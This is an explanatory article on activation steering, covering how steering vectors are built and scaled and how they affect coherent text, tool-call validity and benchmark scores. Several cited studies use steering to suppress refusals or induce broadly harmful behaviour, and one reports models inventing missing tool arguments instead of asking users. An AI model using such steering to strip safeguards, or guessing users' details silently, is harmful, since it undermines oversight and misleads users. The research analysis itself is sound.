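# What activation steering costs in capability, coherent text and valid tool calls

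## What activation steering is, and what an agent needs from its model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. In the simplest version, an engineer adds one fixed vector to these activations. The main alternatives are prompting, which puts instructions into the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Steering leaves both the input and the weights unchanged and adds almost no computation. The engineer can also adjust its strength, since multiplying the vector by a larger number usually shifts the behaviour further.

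A steering vector that makes a model more cautious, or less likely to flatter, can also lower its scores on general benchmarks, garble its text and break the structured commands it uses to operate software. Anyone who wants to run a steered model as an agent, a system in which a program carries out the model's commands, needs to know how large these losses are. Estimating them takes care, because papers often report steering strength in units that do not carry over from one model to another, and because "valid tool call" can mean several things.

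### Where the vector goes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, then converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and runs the model again, whether the text is code or poetry.

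*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as keeping a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Part of the layer, called attention, moves information between token positions, while the rest works on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

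An engineer can add a vector to this sum, just as a layer does. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so one added at layer 13 is normally still present at layer 14 and beyond. Attention can also carry its effects to later tokens.

### How to make the vector

The recipe that most later work starts from is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They begin with multiple-choice questions that have two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. A question for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; "yes" is the corrigible answer. They run the model on the question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and record the residual stream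 at the position of that letter. Then they subtract one recording from the other and average over all the pairs:

v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for pair i with the behaviour, hᵢ⁻ the activation without it, and N the number of pairs. The two prompts differ only in the final letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels in the subtraction. The result, v, is the steering vector. To use it, the engineer picks a layer and a set of token positions and replaces the residual stream x at each of them with

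x' = x + αv

The coefficient α is the steering strength. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative value pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat about eating only dessert at every meal, with the sycophancy vector added at layer 13. Setting α = 2 produced warm agreement, and α = −2 produced an objection about sugar and calories.

Steering works, but its effect varies by behaviour. On 50 test questions per behaviour, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.78 at α = 1 and 0.42 at α = −1. For sycophancy, the probabilities were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not raise the probability of the sycophantic answer. The effect also varies by layer, and in a sweep over the whole 7B model it was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours.

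The choice of token positions also matters, because the same layer and strength, such as layer 13 and α = 2, give a different intervention when the vector is added at different positions. Summaries tend to leave this choice out. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) use steering to control how often an agent calls its tools. They add the vector at every position, including the instructions and the list of tools. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds it only at the last token.

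The vector v captures whatever differed, on average, between the two sets of examples, which may include more than the behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately skewing the examples. They built vectors for ten concepts using a variant of the formula above (the mean for one concept minus the mean over all concepts), and drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. The resulting vectors pointed largely in the topic's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction. The steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Matched pairs guard against this better than loose collections do, but some of what a steering vector adds may still be unrelated to the behaviour it is named after.

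### How strong is α = 2?

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that in practice people choose α by ad hoc tuning, and that steering has no effect if α is too small and degrades the model if it is too large. The chosen value is hard to report meaningfully because α has no fixed unit. It multiplies v, and the lengths of both v and the residual stream it is added to differ between behaviours, layers and models. A typical transformer layer also rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so the effect on the layer's computation depends on the size of the addition relative to the rest of the stream.

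The sensible thing to report, then, is that proportion. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines a relative strength:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

The bars around v denote its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer. (Raj first rescales all the vectors at a layer to one common length, which then takes the place of ‖v‖.)

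Take two invented models, both steered at α = 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of v | 40 | 9 |
| Average length of the residual stream, r | 320 | 30 |
| Length of the added vector, 2v | 80 | 18 |
| Relative strength η | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| α that would give η = 0.25 | 2 | 0.83 |

Model B's vector is shorter, but the same α steers model B more than twice as hard as model A. Someone who found α = 2 harmless in model A and then used it in model B might mistake the effects of stronger steering for fragility in model B.

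Real models differ in the same way. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that the ratio of vector length to stream length ranges from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 family, with no clear relation to model size. A conventional analysis with raw coefficients made larger models look easier to steer. Correcting the units removed this trend, as did correcting either the choice of layer and strength or the measure of the effect.

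Panickssery and colleagues note that the residual stream generally grows exponentially from layer to layer. They equalised the size of their vectors across behaviours but not across layers, and concede that using the same multiplier at every layer could have skewed their finding about which layer works best.

Raw steering coefficients can differ widely between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives* needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model for the same procedure. It attributes the gap mainly to different conventions for vector length. That explanation may be incomplete, since its formula already divides each vector by its length. The scale of the residual stream is another possible explanation.

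An η of 1 isn't a natural unit of steering strength either. In the Qwen vision-language model used in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the residual stream had lengths of roughly 244 to 391, while the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. One unaltered copy of v is therefore about a seventh as long as the stream, and an addition as long as the stream would be about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. *FearCaut-Qwen* scaled its intervention to the vector instead, because the larger addition was expected to produce degenerate text.

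Relative strength lets us compare the sizes of two interventions, but interventions of the same size can have very different effects. Raj tested 109 steering settings against random vectors of the same length, 20 for each setting. The random vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by about 0.001 on average, while the learned ones shifted it by 0.124. The effect depends on direction, as well as layer and position. The average r also doesn't show variation between tokens, which is why Xenos and colleagues scale the addition to the length of the stream at each token. Still, if a paper gives α without either η or the two lengths behind it, readers can't tell how strong the intervention was.

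### What an agent does with the output

An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program, usually called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a web search or a booking system. The model reasons in text about what to do, then writes a tool call. The harness finds the call in the output, runs the tool and appends the result to the text. The model then writes either another call or a final answer. One complete run on a task is called an episode.

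The loop can greatly improve a model's answers, and steering can get the model to use it. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B obscure factual questions and access to live web search. Without steering, the model hardly ever searched and answered 29% of the questions correctly. With a vector that pushed it towards calling tools, it made about 1.1 searches per question and answered 56% correctly.

A small disturbance can do harm at any step in the loop, including the step where the model only reads. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, two older models that were not steered. In some, the model found the right field in the wrong record. For example, when asked for the floor area of one type of hotel room, it gave the area of another.

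Most tool calls are in JSON, a text format that marks structure with braces, quotation marks and commas. Suppose a user wants two seats on a train from Lyon to Paris on 14 May 2027, and an earlier search returned a train with the identifier TGV-6612. The call might be:

```json
{"name": "book_train",
 "arguments": {"train_id": "TGV-6612", "date": "2027-05-14", "seats": 2}}
```

A person reading a chat reply corrects a repeated word or a clumsy clause without noticing, because the context makes the meaning plain. A parser, the code that turns the text of the call into data, applies a fixed grammar and can't use context this way. If the model leaves off the last brace, an ordinary JSON parser returns an error instead of the booking, even though any human could see what the call was meant to do. Some harnesses pass the error back so that the model can try again, which saves the episode but uses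 an extra step.

A small drop in per-token accuracy can break many tool calls. Suppose a call contains 40 tokens that must be exactly right, and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. About 96% of its calls will then be intact, but only about 67% will be if per-token accuracy falls to 99%. The same drop would be hard to notice in a paragraph of prose. In its plain form, the steering edit x' = x + αv applies at the same strength to every token, so a vector meant to soften the model's tone is also added at full strength while the model is writing braces.

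### Five requirements on a call

A tool call must parse, and it must also match the harness's schema for that tool, which is a formal description of the tool's name, its required arguments and their types. A call that meets both requirements can still be useless.

| Requirement | A version of the train booking that fails |
|---|---|
| It parses | The last brace is missing |
| It fits the schema | `"seats": "two"`, or no date, or a tool named `reserve_train` that is not on the list |
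| It names the right tool | `hold_train`, which exists but only keeps the seats for an hour |
| Its arguments are right | `"seats": 1` |
| It runs and advances the task | A call that times out, or a second booking of the same seats |

A tool call is well-formed if it parses, and schema-valid if it also fits the schema. Ordinary code can check both properties, and constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, can prevent many such errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of 18 models on a standard function-calling test and makes a broadly similar distinction. Code can catch unparseable output or an argument of the wrong type, but a plausible wrong value or an unnecessary call is difficult to detect without knowledge of the task.

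Other error lists classify failures differently. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates unsuitable tools from non-existent ones and wrong argument names from wrong values, and it puts external failures, such as a dropped connection, in their own class. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups missing arguments, invented tools and errors reported by the tool in a single category. A figure for "invalid calls" under that definition is not comparable with a figure for calls that fail to parse, and a steering paper that reports only parse failures could miss most of the damage.

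The fifth requirement is the easiest to overlook because the failure isn't visible in the text of the call. *CostBench* (2025), a test of multi-step planning, found that the most common failed call was to a tool whose inputs did not exist yet. In the train example, that would be a booking made before any search had returned an identifier. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists redundant repeats and missing calls among the recurring errors, both of which can be detected only by reading the calls in sequence.

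All five requirements presuppose that the agent should make a call, but it may instead need to answer directly, refuse or ask the user a question. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes an experiment in which users left out information that a tool required, and the models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. If the user in the example had never said how many people were travelling, a call with `"seats": 1` would still parse, fit the schema, name the right tool and run without error, but the agent would have guessed the number of seats when it bought the ticket.

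## Raising the strength until the text breaks down

A steered model that can no longer write a clear paragraph is unlikely to write a valid tool call, and paragraphs are easier to test, so the natural first step is a strength sweep. An engineer runs the same prompts at a series of strengths, from zero to clearly too high. At each strength, the engineer records the target effect (the intended change in behaviour) and coherence (whether the text is fluent, stays on topic and comes to an end).

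### Running the sweep

Researchers usually choose the layer before the strength, because each layer has its own useful range of strengths. Raj scans every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 and finds the one where behaviour differs most between the two. Raj then tries nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, at the nine layers centred on that one, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. In a 32-layer model this takes 118 steered settings, compared with 256 for a full grid. Raj picks the layer on behaviour alone, so this search rejects a layer that steers slightly less well but does far less damage, without measuring the damage.

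*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which moves a model's prose between calm and storm, tests every combination of 28 layers and eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5. It scores all 224 combinations for control and coherence.

Spacing the grid in relative strength η, as that study does, avoids a common waste of effort. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used raw coefficients from 0 to 20 to make Gemma models refuse more often. The steering vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of directions called features. The grid worked well at layer 20 of the 2B model, where 88 of 100 features raised the refusal rate by at least ten percentage points at some coefficient. At layer 24, so much of the grid produced broken text that the main analysis left the layer out. At layer 36 of the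 9B model, 46 of 100 features never raised the refusal rate by ten points.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, requires a grid of steering strengths to have at least five values, with the largest at least four times the smallest and values on both sides of the strength that gives half the full effect. One of 25 grids from Pinto's earlier work met this standard. The grid should also include strengths at which the text clearly fails, so that readers can tell how close the chosen strength is to that point.

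The sweep should include negative strengths even if the engineer only plans to use positive ones, partly because the vector may point the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which the vector separated examples of the concept very well, but adding it pushed the model away from the concept.

The other reason is that positive and negative coefficients may have the same effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B along a feature that seemed to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 87.5% of the replies to questions about the model's nature contained a disclaimer. At a coefficient of 1,000 none did, and at −1,000 only 3.1% did. Someone who had tested only negative coefficients would have concluded that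 strengthening the feature produces more disclaimers and weakening it produces fewer.

The choice of token positions affects both the strength and the content of the intervention. Raj starts adding the vector where the answer begins, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add it everywhere, including the markers of the chat format. In their Qwen model, the residual stream has an average length of 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the reply, so a vector of length 1,000 has a relative strength of 0.63 by the prompt average and 1.19 by the reply average. Xenos and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by scaling the vector to the length of the residual stream at each token.

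### Random directions as controls

Any large enough addition disturbs a model, so a change in its output doesn't prove that the steering vector had a specific effect. The standard control is a matched random direction, which is a random vector of the same length added at the same layer and positions. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares its vectors with random ones of length 1 in one table and with random ones of equal length in another. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of direction.

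Even random vectors can disrupt a model's output. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took a random vector of the same length as its anger vector and added it to GPT-2-XL at a coefficient of 10. The random vector visibly shifted the outputs and changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. A random direction can also happen to affect the behaviour under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steers stories towards or away from social events, found that its one random direction lowered the social measure by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. Researchers need to test several random directions to tell such a coincidence from a general effect. Pinto requires at least five, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen drew 50.

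They also found that a model can write coherent text under random vectors and still break down under a learned one, so a clean result with random vectors doesn't show that the learned one is safe. They suppressed three features together and compared the result with random vectors that changed the residual stream's length and direction by nearly the same amount. Under the joint suppression, 7 of 72 texts had codes where the content should have been, such as a soup recipe listing "Vc. 100+" as an ingredient, compared with 6 of 2,400 under the random vectors. The gap was wider in a Gemma model, where the joint suppression broke 58.3% of texts on unrelated tasks and the random vectors broke 1.7%.

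Raj adds two stricter controls. The first is a vector built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, which keeps what the examples have in common but loses the behaviour. The second is a vector scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the learned vector does, rather than to match its length. The learned vectors had substantially larger effects than either control.

### Why strong steering breaks the text

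The length of the addition still matters a great deal, and simple geometry shows why. Suppose the steering vector v is orthogonal (at right angles) to the residual stream x, which is nearly true of a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a vector η times as long as x gives a steered state x' whose length, by Pythagoras, is √(1 + η²) times the length of x. The cosine similarity between the original and the steered state is then

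cos(x, x') = 1 / √(1 + η²)

| Relative strength η | Cosine with the original state | Angle | Share of squared length that comes from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 11° | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 27° | 20% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° | 80% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 76° | 94% |

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a coefficient of −1,000 in Qwen made the residual stream 1.57 times as long and gave it a cosine of 0.64 with the original. If v is orthogonal to x, the product of these two numbers should be 1, and it is about 1. A cosine of 0.64 corresponds to η = 1.2, about twice the value calculated from the average length over the prompt. When the stream's length varies widely between positions, using the average can understate the strength at most of them.

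Adding a steering vector and subtracting it at the same strength can disturb the stream by different amounts, because real steering vectors need not be orthogonal to it. If v has a cosine of 0.2 with x, then at η = 1 the steered state has a cosine of 0.77 with the original when v is added and 0.63 when it is subtracted.

The cosine matters because of normalisation, the rescaling each layer applies to the stream before using it. Adding v makes the stream longer, so the rescaling shrinks the original content by exactly the factor in the second column. At η = 0.2, the layer receives that content at 98% of its usual size. At η = 4, it receives it at 24%, alongside a much larger component that is the same for every prompt. The differences between one prompt and another, or between the third word of a sentence and the fourth, are still present but small.

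Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, who wrote *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens in the limit. Later layers read only normalised input, so what they add to the stream stays bounded however large α becomes. Next to αv it eventually counts for nothing. The model normalises the stream once more before turning it into scores for the next token, and as α grows without limit those scores approach

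LN(±v) · Wᵀ

where LN is the normalisation, W the matrix that converts a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the sign is that of α. The prompt appears nowhere in this expression. Neither does anything the model has written so far.

A model in this state gives the same probabilities at every step. If the software always picks the most likely token, the output is one token repeated endlessly. If it samples, the output is a handful of tokens in random order, and it ends only if the end marker is among them. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and under a "coding" vector "robot", "automated" and "widget". The leading token can also be a full stop or a dash. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports the same outcome in experiments on the older model Claude 3 Sonnet. Forcing a feature to about 100 times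 its highest observed value typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. A model in this state can't write a valid tool call, because it would have to open a brace, write an argument and close the brace in order, which requires different probabilities at each position.

Text goes wrong well before this limit, in different ways. When three features were suppressed together, Qwen's recipe kept its headings and layout but its ingredients turned into codes, and its account of a car engine became the phrase "high-pressure" repeated over and over.

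### How the effect and the damage grow

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* offers a theory of how fast the benefits and costs of steering rise as strength increases from zero to the limit. The theory describes a much simpler model than a transformer. Each context (the text so far) has one freely adjustable vector, and a single matrix converts it into next-token scores, with no attention or normalisation. Each concept is a fixed set of tokens that doesn't overlap with any other concept's, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. The probability of a token depends only on whether it belongs to the same concept as the context. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the assumption about contexts is unrealistic and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a neat set of tokens.

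Under these assumptions, the average change in probability of the tokens in a concept C is

Δp(C | α) = (1 / 2|C|) · [tanh((ν(α) + r) / 2) − r′]

Here |C| is the number of tokens in C, and r, r′ and the function ν depend on the concept and the context. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is S-shaped, so the target effect rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Since ν differs between contexts, the same α can put one prompt on the steep part of the curve and another on the flat part.

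As α increases, the probability of most individual tokens instead rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so at moderate strength the model can still choose from many words that fit the concept. At higher strength, probability concentrates on the few tokens that the vector boosts most.

The theory measures cost by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. For small α the increase is

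ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · α² · Σⱼ πⱼ · Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is how common context j is, and M scores each token by how much likelier it is after examples of the concept than after the other examples. The variance is large when the vector favours some plausible next words strongly over others.

The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the bottom of the loss curve, where the slope is zero in every direction. A small step therefore raises the loss very little. If α = 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, α = 0.2 adds about 0.04 and α = 0.3 about 0.09. Over the same range the target effect grows roughly in proportion to α, provided the S-curve has begun to climb. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that gentle steering can achieve enough to justify the damage. But an increase in loss too small to detect at one strength can be four times as large at double the strength.

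Taimeskhanov and his co-authors tested the predictions on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer model with nine million parameters to one with eight billion. In all of them, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0. It levelled off for large α, as the normalisation limit implies, so the quadratic growth holds only near zero. The S-shaped target effect appeared in most cases but not for every concept, and it was least reliable when they steered early layers.

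Cross-entropy on web text is also an average over ordinary prose, so a steering vector could barely change it and still seriously damage the model's predictions at the few tokens where a tool call needs one particular character.

### Measuring coherence

Perplexity, the oldest automatic measure of text quality, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can compute the steered model's perplexity on existing human text, which tests its predictions but not its writing, or they can have the steered model write something and compute the perplexity of that text under the unsteered model.

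The second version catches word salad but can misjudge two other kinds of text. Repetitive text can score well, because a language model gives a phrase a high probability once it has occurred a few times. Text that has changed as intended can score badly. For example, steering a model to write like a pirate makes its text less probable under the original model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this kind of likelihood score penalized genuine changes of voice in their experiments.

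Repetition counts cover one of these gaps. A typical rule, which they also used, flags a text that is very short or repeats a word six or more times in a row, but such rules miss repeated phrases. When they steered Qwen's disclaimer feature at a coefficient of 500, the rule flagged none of the 96 replies. Yet only 12 avoided repeating five-word sequences and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Such rules also missed most of the recipes with codes for ingredients, which perplexity caught.

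A steered model may also fail to stop, which is a practical problem for an agent because the harness waits until the output ends. The simplest measure is the share of outputs that reach the length limit without an end marker. The limit has to be generous, because a test that cuts every text off at 30 or 40 tokens can't detect a model that never stops. Outputs of normal length can still be degraded. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering every token of Qwen3.6-27B at a high coefficient raised cross-entropy and lowered the coherence score without making the replies longer.

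That coherence score came from a judge, a second language model that grades each text. Judges can detect contradictions and changes of subject that no counting rule would find. Their weakness for agent work is that a judge grading fluency, like a human reader, may well overlook a wrong character that a parser would reject. Their grades also depend heavily on their instructions. When Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", their judge accepted texts full of words like "cold" and "sad", which created a false early rise in the curve. A stricter prompt with counterexamples removed most of that rise.

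Broken text can also distort measures of the target effect. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) steered 16 models to refuse less often and counted refusals by keyword. In two Qwen models, the strongest steering produced such poor text that the keyword classifier counted it as refusals.

Dropping broken outputs before computing the effect changes what the result means. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of outputs at layer 20, so their refusal rates cover only the remaining texts. Pinto also drops incoherent runs, which at one strength left only 8 of about 200 pairs. In another case, which Pinto excluded, the measured effect rose to 0.995 and then fell to roughly zero as the text became incoherent. Because the curve was fitted to that fall as well, its midpoint lay beyond the strength at which the text had failed. Results from a sweep should therefore include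 the share of broken outputs at every strength, alongside the effect among the rest.

Some papers combine behaviour and coherence into one score, which hides the trade-off between them. If the score is their product, a setting with 0.9 for behaviour and 0.4 for coherence ties with one that has 0.6 for both, though few people would want the first in an agent. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares methods in a better way. It fixes a coherence level, uses binary search to find the coefficient at which each method reaches that level, and compares the target effects there. The search relies on coherence falling steadily as strength rises, which a coarse sweep can check first.

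### Where the damage sets in

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an early sweep of steering strength that covers both text and benchmarks. They steered layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at every token with vectors of length 1, so the coefficient equals the length of the added vector. They compared four ways of making these vectors, including contrastive activation addition and their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder to choose the vector's contents.

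Perplexity on 100 web documents, averaged over nine steering goals, began to rise sharply near a coefficient of 40 for all four methods. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro stayed close to normal below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, then approached zero. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers, and that the drop reflects lost formatting as much as lost knowledge. Above 150, all four methods produced, in the paper's words, "absurdly incoherent output".

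The same paper shows how easily an engineer can choose a strength in the damaged range. Soo and colleagues picked strengths by multiplying a behaviour score by a coherence score on 33-token completions. For expressing love, the best coefficient on this model was 80, twice the value at which perplexity had begun to climb. The sample texts at 80 are readable and affectionate, but a sentence or two of open-ended prose is easy for a model to write.

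The figure of 40 is a raw length, at one layer of one small model. The sweeps of 2026 find the same pattern at very different coefficients:

- *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added vectors to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once, trying to induce broadly harmful behaviour. At α = 1 a judge passed all 313 replies as coherent, but only one showed the behaviour. At α = 3 it passed 63, and at α = 5 only 4.
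- In *Targeted Neuron Modulation*, contrastive activation addition changed refusal rates at moderate strength across the 16 models, and text quality fell sharply beyond 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, control was best in the middle layers at moderate to high relative strength, and coherence fell at the high end of the same range. Entering a storm from calm prose was easier than leaving one.
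- *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For five of them there was a stretch in which the target effect rose while fluency stayed high, and for large α fluency fell.

Most of these sweeps contain a usable range of strengths, but beyond it the damage can increase quickly. In the Qwen3.5-27B experiment, tripling α reduced the share of replies that passed from all of them to one in five.

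Converting these coefficients to relative strength doesn't produce one threshold that holds for every model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements make the conversion possible for three models, and it is based here on the average length of the stream over the prompt. Vocabulary variety is relative to the same model without steering, and a text counts as intact if it has varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence.

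| Model | Coefficient | Average stream length | Relative strength | Vocabulary variety | Intact texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −200 | 772 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 35 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 83% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 500 | 1,577 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 13% |

A relative strength of about 0.3 can leave text almost untouched in one setup and ruin it in another. The features and prompts differ between the rows, so the results don't rank the models. Doubling Gemma's coefficient to −400 cut its vocabulary variety to 0.36.

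Differences in length can also make comparisons between vectors misleading. *Creative Collision* (2026) steered a model towards the personas of two directors and reported the surprising result that a blend of the two did less damage than either alone at high strength. This is mostly because the blend steered the model more weakly at the same nominal coefficient. The two vectors each have length 1 and the cosine between them is about 0.29, so their average has a length of only 0.80.

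### Why weak steering sometimes raises a score

MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly at low strength for three of the four methods in the sweep by Soo and colleagues, who suggest that a little steering might act as "beneficial noise". They compare it to NEFTune, which improves fine-tuning by adding noise to a model's inputs. The analogy is loose because NEFTune adds noise during training, when the weights can adapt to it, while steering is applied after training.

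The evidence on sign is against noise as the explanation, at least for behaviour. If noise were responsible, a random vector of the same length should help about as much, and so should the same vector with its sign reversed. In *Narrative Lookahead*, opposite signs had opposite effects. Steering at a strength of 16 raised the social measure by 23.7 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 17.8 in the other, both relative to a random vector. At 32, it rose by 33.9 points and fell by 24.9.

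Task scores also depend on the steering vector's direction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* raised results on MGSM, a set of maths problems in many languages, with a vector for each language. The learned vectors scored 65.87, while random vectors of equal length scored 62.43, and the learned vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages. This is good evidence that noise doesn't explain the whole gain, though a random vector could still contribute part of it. Running MMLU-Pro with the reversed vectors and with several random ones, at the same low strength, would settle whether the rise that Soo and colleagues saw also depends on direction.

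A more likely explanation is that the vector sometimes pushes the model towards behaviour that raises its score on the task. The zero slope in the theory of steering strength requires a perfectly trained model and applies to loss on that model's own training data. No real model is at its best on every benchmark, so steering in one direction may well raise a score and steering in the opposite direction lower it. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) uses this deliberately. In Llama-3.2-1B, its vectors raised accuracy on commonsense and maths questions as α increased from zero, but accuracy began to fall at α = 0.5.

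A small rise in score may also be due to chance. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared answers to 512 maths problems with and without steering, and found that steering corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no consistent net gain. When answers change in both directions like this, a small test can easily show a gain by chance. Soo and colleagues used ten questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 categories, so one more correct answer raises the score by 0.7 percentage points.

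## Testing for losses on general benchmarks

A steered model can write fluent text and still get facts or arithmetic wrong. Researchers therefore also compare its scores with the unsteered model's on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They commonly report that steering does little harm, but most of these tests are much easier than an agent's work, and some of the published figures are worse than the accompanying text suggests.

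### Reports of little harm

Panickssery and colleagues tested for losses on MMLU in the 2023 paper that introduced contrastive activation addition. They took ten questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, reduced the options to two, and recorded the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the right letter. The average was 0.63 without steering. When they added or subtracted each of their seven behaviour vectors at layer 14 with a multiplier of 1, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance.

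Guessing between two options gives 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered its score by 0.06, nearly half of that margin. Because the measure averages probabilities instead of counting right answers, we can't tell whether the model chose more wrong letters or just became less sure of the right ones.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six chat models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They used three behaviour vectors at multipliers of −1.5 and 1.5, which gives six steered conditions per model. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with a largest change that is "typically below 5%". That fits four of the six models on MMLU:

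| Model | Without steering | Lowest with steering | Highest with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 |

Llama 7B did worse in all six steered conditions, by 3.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Gemma 7B scored exactly 22.0 every time, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering could hardly lower a score that was already so low, so the Gemma results are not evidence about the effect of steering.

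The Qwen 7B row is the oddest, because one condition raised the score by 12.3 points. The unsteered score of 46.1 is suspiciously low. The smaller 3B model scored 66.6 on the same test, and another study, described below, measured the same 7B model at 70.4. Li and colleagues' scoring may have failed to parse many of the model's answers. If so, steering may have raised the score by changing the format of the answers without making more of them correct. It's worth checking that the unsteered score is plausible before comparing it with steered scores.

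The TriviaQA results are also puzzling. Each of the four Qwen models has the same score with and without steering, to one decimal place, although the same vectors changed Qwen 7B's MMLU score by many points. The paper describes adding the vector to the prompt's tokens in one section and to the tokens after the prompt in another, so it is hard to tell which tokens were steered.

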